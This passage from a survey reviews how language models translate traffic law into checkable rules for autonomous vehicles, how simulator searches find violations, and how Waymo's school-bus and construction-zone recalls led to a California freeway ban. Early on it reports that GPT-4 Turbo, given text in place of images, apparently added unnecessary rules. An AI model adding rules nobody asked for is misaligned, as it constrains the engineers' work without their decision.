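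Each query cost about $0.08. The paper's title gives this as the cost per violation, but only 15% of the repairs for S8 worked, so a working repair there would take nearly seven queries on average, or about $0.50. Analysing the record and querying the model took between three and a half and 12 minutes per scenario, and each candidate repair then needed a replay.

The average success rate was 51% with images and 18% with text. Images show where vehicles are relative to each other, which is hard to describe in words. They made no difference in S6, where the model needed only the weather, the speed and the speed limit. The text version usually cost slightly more, and it produced longer answers, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the model was adding unnecessary rules. Newer models may handle long descriptions better than GPT-4 Turbo did.

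The threshold for a near miss also mattered. Sun and colleagues allowed up to ten queries at each setting and recorded whether any produced a working repair.

| Threshold | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios repaired, out of 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With a low threshold, the first picture comes too late to show the cause. In S1, for example, the car is already blocking the other vehicle. With a threshold of 20, the car has not yet begun to turn, so the picture shows nothing wrong. Some of the variation may be due to chance. If 15% of repairs work, ten queries will all fail about one time in five. But S8 failed at five of the seven thresholds, which would rarely happen by chance.

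Sun and colleagues chose 15 using the same eight scenarios on which they report results, and other violations may need another value. The number's meaning also varies by duty, since 15 is about 15 metres from another road user under the collision formula but 15 km/h below the limit under a simple speed limit.

A record can also lead a model to write a rule that fits the recorded cases but few others. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) had language models revise rules that predict whether a drive will meet a safety requirement. In their worked example, a rule predicts success if the car is moving and the vehicle in front is less than 5 units of distance away. A run with a gap of 4.2 fails, but a search finds that it would pass with a gap of 4.0, so the model lowers the limit to 4.1.

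The new rule fits both runs, but it also predicts success for a car that is almost touching the one in front, at any speed. Automated checks ensure that a revision doesn't contradict the other rules or spoil a previously correct prediction. They use only the recorded runs, so they can't catch a mistake that no run shows. Gaaloul and colleagues warn of such overfitting and treat a revised rule as a hypothesis that doesn't by itself widen the safety limits. FixDrive avoids one version of the problem because it changes the car's settings, not the legal specification.

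### From a statute to a formula

Before a model can translate a provision, the right provision has to be in the prompt. A car approaching roadworks may come under a general speed limit, a lower one for the work zone and a ban on overtaking. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, address this with a hierarchy of 227 tags for traffic situations, such as "road, intersection, T-intersection". They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one situation. Their pipeline then works as follows:

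1. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, answers yes or no for each pair of a provision and a tag: does the provision describe a situation with this feature? Jian and colleagues leave the model unchanged but train a short addition to the prompt for each tag.
2. For a given traffic situation, the program retrieves every provision whose tags are all present.
3. The model sorts what these provisions require into things the car must do and things it must not do.

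The output consists of sentences, so an engineer still has to define predicates before a program can check them on a trace.

Jian and colleagues tested their method on 5,897 scenarios from a Chinese dataset. They cut these into 104,608 segments, which contained 896 different combinations of tags, and wrote the correct requirements for each combination by hand. They report improvements of 29.1%, 36.9% and 38.2% over the best alternative method. These are differences in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the output includes most of what it should and little that it shouldn't.

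| Task | Best alternative | New pipeline | Difference in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching provisions to tags | 0.513 | 0.804 | 29.1 | 57% |
| Stating what the car must do | 0.364 | 0.733 | 36.9 | 101% |
| Stating what the car must not do | 0.390 | 0.772 | 38.2 | 98% |

Jian and colleagues call the last two gains relative, but the scores roughly doubled, which is a relative gain of about 100%. All the methods used the same small model, so the comparison doesn't show how a larger model would perform.

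For the two lower rows, F1 measures how many words the output shares with the correct answer. "Reduce speed below 60 km/h" shares four of its five words with "reduce speed below 30 km/h", so it would score 0.8 even though the limit is twice as high. A high score shows that the pipeline usually identifies the right kind of behaviour, but the numbers in each requirement need a separate check.

An error in matching can make a provision apply in too few situations, because the program retrieves a provision only when all its tags are present. Without the trained additions, Qwen3-8B found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. For example, it linked provisions about traffic lights to pedestrian crossings that they don't mention, so the program would not retrieve those provisions at lights without a crossing. The additions raised the share of assigned tags that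 were correct to 76%.

Jian and colleagues also used the pipeline to build a monitor, which they ran at a national competition for autonomous vehicles. Twenty systems from research institutions drove on real roads among simulated vehicles, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The monitor reported that more than half failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings, and that 85% crossed or straddled lane markings illegally. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, but if they reviewed only the violations it reported, they would not have found any that it missed.

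*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* goes further and produces executable logic. The test used 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. One bans a driver from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with such a line. A single prompt took GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, through four stages:

1. Identify who must do or avoid what, under which conditions and with what exceptions.
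2. Describe the scene, including facts that the rule leaves out, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
3. Turn the scene and the rule into logical conditions.
4. Write the result as Prolog code with a short explanation.

Human reviewers judged 15 of the staged prompt's 20 translations correct. A prompt with 19 worked examples but no stages produced 12 correct translations. The staged prompt got four rules right that this prompt got wrong, and one wrong that it got right, a difference small enough that it could be chance. With simplified English input, the prompt without stages produced 11 correct translations.

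One translation changed "or" to "and" in a rule that a lane was for traffic going straight or turning left. No method captured the rule that a driver must not start to overtake if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. Vague terms became predicates such as "safe distance" without a number, so the code looked complete although nobody had decided what the terms legally required. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent ban on moving, because ordinary Prolog has no operators for time.

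Newer models do better on clear instructions. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026) used one model call to write a logic program and another to judge whether it matched the instruction, while a compiler checked the code. If either check failed, the model used the criticism to try again. The resulting programs calculate the probability that a path complies with the rules, and Kohaut and colleagues use them to predict where other road users will go.

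They tested the loop on seven short rules of their own. The rules required, for example, that cyclists not exceed 25 km/h and that they use a bike lane within five metres unless they are at an intersection.

| Model | Accepted at first attempt | Accepted in the end | Accepted programs that people found correct | Judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% |
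| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 86% | 75% |
| Qwen3 27B | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 100% | 52% |

The two weaker judges failed in different ways. The Gemma judge accepted a program that people found wrong, a mistake that could put a faulty rule into use. The Qwen judge agreed with people only about half the time, but every program it accepted was correct, so its mistakes must have been rejecting good programs, which wastes time.

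These seven rules already contain most of the numbers, so perfect scores on them don't show that the models can interpret a statute. In the prompt's examples, too, Kohaut and colleagues defined vague terms with numbers they chose themselves. Keeping "a safe distance" from pedestrians becomes staying more than two metres away, and being "slow" at a crossing becomes driving below 5 km/h.

In October 2026, *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* reported using a language model to turn ten traffic regulations into triggering conditions and limits on behaviour. These guided a search for situations in which Apollo 7.0 breaks the law, and the search produced violations of all ten regulations. This use needs less precision than drafting enforcement rules, because a poor translation wastes simulator time, whereas in an enforcement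 rule it would affect how the car drives.

### Errors that run without complaint

Drafts that run and look plausible are more dangerous than drafts with invalid syntax, which a compiler catches immediately. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a test in which a model translated several rules into code that the researchers accepted as correct. They found errors in three of the translations only while preparing the paper. In one, a condition was always true, so the code could never detect a violation. Four kinds of error recur in the work on traffic law, and each needs its own check.

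| Error | Example | Check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong provision retrieved | a general speed limit instead of the one for a work zone | compare the retrieved provisions with a lawyer's list for sample situations |
| Scope narrowed | a bad-weather limit that applies only in the fast lane | have a solver look for a case that the law covers and the rule doesn't |
| Exception dropped | a ban on passing a red light that omits the permission to turn right | translate the formula back into words and compare it with the statute |
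| Conduct oversimplified | a sudden stop for any obstacle within five metres | run the rule on ordinary drives and measure delays and hard braking |

To check a draft rule's scope, an engineer writes the article's conditions by hand and uses the solver to find a situation in which the article applies but the draft doesn't. Article 46 applies in fog when visibility is below 50 metres. If the draft's conditions are "fog" and "fast lane", the solver might return a car in the slow lane in fog with 40 metres of visibility. The engineer can also search for situations in which the draft applies but the article doesn't, such as a car in the fast lane in fog with 200 metres of visibility, where the draft imposes a limit that the article does not. The solver can also look for any drive that breaks the rule, and if none exists, the rule restricts nothing.

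Round-trip translation is a promising method for exceptions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested it on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code. A model translates a rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies the step that went wrong and repairs it, up to three times.

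Comparing the formulas can miss an exception that was lost in the first step. Suppose the law requires a stop at red except when turning right, but the first formula is only "if red, stop". The English version will also omit the exception, so the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore treat agreement between the formulas as necessary but not sufficient. They also compare the English version with the original rule, using a program that estimates whether each text implies the other. By this measure, rules that failed the solver's check had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as far from the original as those that passed.

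A lawyer can make the same comparison without reading any logic, by reading the rule in English beside the statute. For LawBreaker's version of Article 38, the lawyer would easily see that the English requires a car to move off at a green light, while the statute only permits it.

The choice of model also affects the checks. With Claude Opus 4.6, finding and repairing the faulty step worked better than translating the whole rule again. With GPT-5.2, repair had no such advantage because the model often identified the wrong step as faulty. Using Claude only to find the faulty step, and GPT-5.2 for everything else, restored the advantage.

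Sometimes the model omits an exception because the exception wasn't in the text it received. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026), which compares translations of a law by the decisions they lead to, gave each model only the provision to be translated, without the definitions and exceptions in other articles. A model that received only the red-light clause of the Chinese Article 38, without the separate paragraph on right turns, would write a ban without the exception. Back-translation would not reveal the omission, because the result would match the clause. The reviewer has to compare the draft with the whole article and any others that modify it.

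Human review is still important even when AI-written rules pass every automated check. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) describes AI-written rules for the European Union's data protection law that were consistent and ran correctly but got the scope of exceptions wrong. Human reviewers found these errors, which automated checks did not reliably catch.

Oversimplified conduct is harder to spot by reading the rules, because a sudden stop does prevent the collision the rule is meant to prevent. Wang and colleagues do not report testing o1's rules on ordinary drives, such as Apollo's 269 stock scenarios. Comparing hard braking in those scenarios with the five-metre rule on and off would show how often the rule stops the car unnecessarily.

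## Testing whether a vehicle obeys its rules, in simulation and on the road

When engineers replay a known violation with a new rule switched on, they test that rule only in the situation that prompted it. To find other situations in which a vehicle breaks the law, they run a search program in a simulator. The quality of the search depends on how accurately its formulas express the law, and one way to check the formulas is to apply them to recordings of human traffic.

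### Searching for violations

LawBreaker uses fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically varied inputs to make it fail. Each input is a traffic scenario. The program can change where the ego vehicle starts, how other vehicles and pedestrians move, where obstacles lie, the time of day and the weather. The search has five steps:

1. List the violation formulas for the laws under test. Sun and colleagues had 82 for their 24 Chinese laws.
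2. Generate 20 random scenarios and have Apollo drive through each one.
3. Score every drive on every violation formula that is still open. A score of zero or more means that the drive matches the formula, so the program saves the scenario and crosses the formula off.
4. For each formula still open, keep the scenario that came closest to matching it.
5. Breed 20 new scenarios from those, by mixing features of two parents and making small random changes, and return to step 3.

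Suppose the speed limit is 80 km/h and the violation formula is F(speed > 80). Three drives with top speeds of 62, 71 and 78 km/h score −18, −9 and −2, so the program keeps the third. If a slow lorry held Apollo back in that drive, Apollo might reach 81 km/h in a new version with the lorry farther away. That drive would score 1, and the program would have found a violation.

A run starts with 20 scenarios and breeds 20 more generations of 20, for a total of 420. Sun and colleagues compared these with 420 purely random scenarios, and repeated the comparison four times on each of three road layouts. The table shows the average number of formulas matched, out of 82.

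| Road layout | Apollo 5.0, search | Apollo 5.0, random | Apollo 6.0, search | Apollo 6.0, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction with lights | 23.5 | 21.3 | 25.0 | 21.3 |
| Slow and stationary vehicles to overtake | 16.3 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 20.3 |
| Two-way road with a signalled junction | 24.5 | 23.8 | 23.5 | 18.8 |

Single runs of the search matched 15 to 27 formulas, and random runs matched 14 to 26. On average, runs with breeding matched 23 formulas, only three more than runs with random traffic.

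The scores may be part of the problem. Whether a pedestrian has priority is a yes-or-no variable, so the program can't distinguish a scenario in which a pedestrian has almost reached the crossing from one with no pedestrians. It also ranks possible parents by score across all the formulas, so a car 2 km/h below the speed limit ranks as closer to a breach than a car 5 metres short of a stop line.

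The results describe old software, since Apollo 5.0 dates from 2019 and Apollo 6.0 from 2020. Apollo broke 14 laws in the search, which also produced 173 scenarios that ended in accidents, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the increase to the deep-learning model in Apollo 6.0, which drove more aggressively. But each version drove about 5,040 scenarios, so the accident rates were 1.5% and 1.9%, and chance could explain the difference.

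They also counted an accident under a law whenever the vehicle broke that law in the same drive. Some accidents are therefore counted under the article on warning signals, although a missing signal may have had nothing to do with the crash.

The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of other road users because its perception module was still under development. The tests therefore exclude failures caused by misread camera images. Delays between the simulator and Apollo could have caused some of the faults. Sun and colleagues reran each reported problem at least three times but accept that this can't rule out a fault in the simulator.

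Later tools use more targeted searches. *VioHawk* describes one that steers the vehicle towards areas where it may not legally drive. This tool reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many known violations as existing tools in the same time. It also found 17 previously unreported violations, nine in Apollo 7.0 and eight in Apollo 8.0.

These counts can't show whether Apollo improved from one version to the next. Each team chose which laws and roads to use and set its own criteria for when two violations were different. A better search also finds more faults in the same software.

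### Checking the formulas on human traffic

A simulator search tests the vehicle on the assumption that the formulas are correct. Engineers can test the formulas too by running them on recorded human traffic, because if a large share of drivers seem to break a rule, the engineers have to find out why. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their formulas for German motorway rules this way, using recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles.

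| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Do not brake without reason | 94.9% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.9% |
| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not stop, reverse or make a U-turn; leave an emergency lane in a jam | 100% |
| All of these rules | 36.6% |

The 100% figures are weak evidence about the drivers, because nobody in the recordings stopped or reversed and no traffic jam required an emergency lane. They show that these formulas raised no false alarms. Each recording lasts only several seconds, and drivers would have many more chances to break a rule over a whole journey.

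About 63.4% of the vehicles broke at least one rule. The separate violation rates add up to 65.3%, so hardly any vehicle broke two. Almost no driver both followed too closely and exceeded the speed limit, which makes sense because a driver stuck behind another car has little opportunity to speed.

The safe-distance rule, which 37% of vehicles broke, assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. People need longer than that, so a realistic value would produce even more violations. But the rule may be too strict for drivers who are about to overtake. Under Maierhofer and colleagues' values, a car doing 130 km/h behind a lorry doing 80 km/h needs a gap of about 52 metres. A driver who closes to 40 metres and then pulls out breaks the rule, although many people overtake like this. Counting those cases separately would show how much of the 37% they explain.

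Other thresholds come from human behaviour in the first place. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *No driver, No Regulation?*, built a monitor for Chinese traffic law that runs on the vehicle and checks its planned manoeuvres. Where the law gave no number for changing lanes, they took one from motorway recordings:

- The vehicle behind in the new lane must be at least 14 metres away. Most drivers moved over with 14 to 20 metres to spare, and most of the drivers behind them slowed by less than 0.35 metres per second squared. Yu and colleagues treat this as ordinary caution.
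- The car may straddle the line for at most six seconds, because 99.92% of lane changes took less time than that.
- The car must be at least 2.3 seconds from hitting the vehicle in front.

Yu and colleagues chose the six-second limit so that fewer than one lane change in a thousand would violate it. A low violation rate in the same recordings is therefore not evidence that six seconds is the right limit. A 14-metre gap may be ample in the congested sections of the recordings, but at 110 km/h the driver behind covers it in less than half a second.

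The monitor reported many violations of the rules on speed and following distance, which Yu and colleagues attribute to congestion. In one example, a car in the innermost lane was travelling at 58 km/h where the minimum was 110 km/h. Drivers in a traffic jam can't reach that speed, so the violation rate mostly measures how bad the jam was. Yu and colleagues suggest a later step that would cancel such violations.

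At a junction with traffic lights, the monitor also required each car to stay within a "virtual lane", a curved path calculated from the map with no tolerance. Many drivers strayed outside it. Yu and colleagues list this requirement under Article 38, but the engineers added it and it does not appear in the article.

They also read the article as a ban on entering the junction on yellow, however close the car is to the line. They report that all the traffic-light violations in their totals were on yellow, although one of their illustrated examples shows a car crossing on red. They attribute the violations to China's light punishment for running a yellow light. Some of the drivers may have been too close to stop, and British or Dutch law would have let them continue.

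A high violation rate can come from a strict threshold, a missing exception, an invented duty or drivers who break the law. An engineer can often tell these apart by looking at the violations one by one. If most of them disappear when the engineer relaxes the threshold by a tenth, the result depends on the exact threshold. If they cluster in one circumstance, such as a jam, the guard may be missing an exception, and the engineer can check whether the law contains one. If drivers exceed a posted limit by 20 km/h on an open road, the formula is probably right, and raising the threshold until most people comply would make a common offence acceptable for the vehicle.

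### A test plan for a rule set

Most weaknesses in the experiments on enforcement rules have known remedies, and a team can plan for them before writing any rules.

Before rule-writing begins, the team should set aside some scenarios and hide them from the people or models writing the rules. These should cover whole junctions and whole types of situation, because two variants of one junction are so alike that passing the second adds little evidence. AgentSpec's driving rules were not tested on scenarios held out this way.

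**Tests should vary speeds and layouts.** For a rule about yellow lights, five approach speeds, six distances from the line and ten junctions give 300 scenarios. Test values should fall on both sides of every threshold in the law and in the rule. For example, the weakness of the ten-metre collision rule appears only at higher speeds.

**Run every scenario with the rules off and on.** Each pair of runs has one of four outcomes.

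| Rules off | Rules on | Result | Example count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Lawful | The rules prevented a breach | 54 |
| Breach | Breach | The rules failed | 6 |
| Lawful | Lawful | No legal difference; check for delay and hard braking | 231 |
| Lawful | Breach | The rules caused a breach | 9 |

In this invented example, the rules caused nine breaches even though the share of lawful drives rose from 80% to 95%. To find such breaches, the program has to check every duty in every run, including duties unrelated to the rule. A rule that stops the car for obstacles, for instance, may leave it standing in a junction. Someone should also watch a sample of the drives that passed, since Apollo twice crashed in μDrive's tests while satisfying the formulas for the articles it had broken.

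**False alarms are best counted on ordinary drives.** A test set full of violations makes any rule look accurate. Suppose a rule intervenes in 90% of drives that are heading for a breach and in 5% of those that are not. If half the drives in the test set are heading for a breach, 95% of the interventions are justified. If only one drive in a thousand is, as might be the case on real roads, fewer than 2% are justified. The 269 stock scenarios for Apollo are therefore better for counting false alarms than the eight violation scenarios.

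**Each scenario needs many runs.** If a car passes all 20 runs of a scenario (the number used for FixDrive), its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

The team should rerun every test scenario, including those that have passed for years, whenever the law, the maps, the rules or the driving software change. An amendment to the law can alter a guard, and an update to the planner can alter what a setting does.

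### Waymo and the school buses

Failures of Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, show why reruns and held-out layouts matter. They show that software can fail when a legal duty arises in a form its developers had not prepared for. Waymo's reports to regulators don't describe formal rules like those in LawBreaker or AgentSpec, so these failures aren't evidence for or against that approach.

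In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and stay stopped until the signals end. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then set off too soon, with the best-known cases in Austin, Texas. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in.

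Waymo's software includes a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a fault in this feature by changing how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on. The first known case was on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo sent out a fix that gives staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. On 2 December, it decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

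A test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed the fault, along with some of the behavior behind the red-light complaints about Tesla. The scenario has to run until the bus retracts its arm. Rerunning such a scenario on the August release would probably have exposed the problem before the release reached the fleet in mid-September.

It is less clear whether the fix worked. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions five subsequent violations and a letter in which NHTSA asked Waymo to document its response to similar incidents by 20 January 2026. The last citation in the recall report dates from 14 November, three days before the update had reached every vehicle, so the report can't show whether the fix worked.

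### Construction zones and a freeway ban

The failures in construction zones recurred. Waymo described the events up to June in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described the November incidents in a statement that appears in the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
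|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures. |
| 18 May | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides on a recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. |
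| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software. Freeway driving begins to resume on 25 June. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. |

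Waymo said that in some of the earlier incidents the software failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. The June update was meant to address both problems and to make a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones. NHTSA listed the recall under software, with a report from Waymo dated 12 June.

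Each remedy followed one set of closures and failed to prevent the next. Waymo changed its operations after cars in Phoenix missed signs on ramps, but a month later cars in another city drove through a line of cones. The June update also covered cones, but in November three more cars entered a closure. The DMV's spokesperson called these "recurring incursions" and said the events of 18 May were similar. Road crews can arrange signs, cones, barriers and vehicles in many ways, so past closures are a poor guide to the next one. Testing a fix on closures from a city that was not used to develop it would better show how well it works elsewhere.

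The incidents also came in clusters, with five entries on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Human drivers misread the same roadworks too, but each judges separately, while cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure until someone takes them off the road. That is a reason to stop the whole fleet after the first incident, as well as to test thoroughly.

The incident on 6 November involved a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Drivers may have no sign or signal to follow, only the officers' actions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. A rule about red lights or closed lanes would not have covered this situation.

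The ban became public on 17 November. It applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Potter adds that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets, but kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

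Within days, Waymo issued two more recalls, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other concerning people directing traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported that the recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, and described cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. One of the two recalls still had no fix at the end of November.

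Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the construction closures on Route 101. The company also claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. Both claims could be true even if its cars repeatedly broke the law, since a car can drive through a closed lane without hitting anyone.

### Who answers for a breach

Police can fine the driver of a speeding car. When nobody is driving, lawmakers have to decide who else is responsible, and the four jurisdictions below have made different choices.

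The California DMV can restrict or suspend the permits of companies that operate autonomous vehicles. In 2022 it let Pony.ai return to the road only with a safety driver, and it later suspended the company's permit again, according to the California State Assembly. New rules in 2026 also allow the authorities to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* explains. Emergency officials can now order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and its cars have two minutes to comply. A company that ignores such an order risks its permit, according to Sierra Daily News. Obeying these orders is a new legal duty that no older test set contains.

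Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys where nobody on board is in charge. Much of the scheme depends on regulations that ministers make under the Act.

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain it and is liable for the harm it causes, even when the keeper is not at fault. The keeper must also provide a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre from a distance.

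Some Chinese cities have written their own rules. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations direct the police to deal with the owner or manager when a fully autonomous car breaks a traffic law with no driver on board. If a defect caused an accident, the owner can pay the victim and then seek compensation from the manufacturer.
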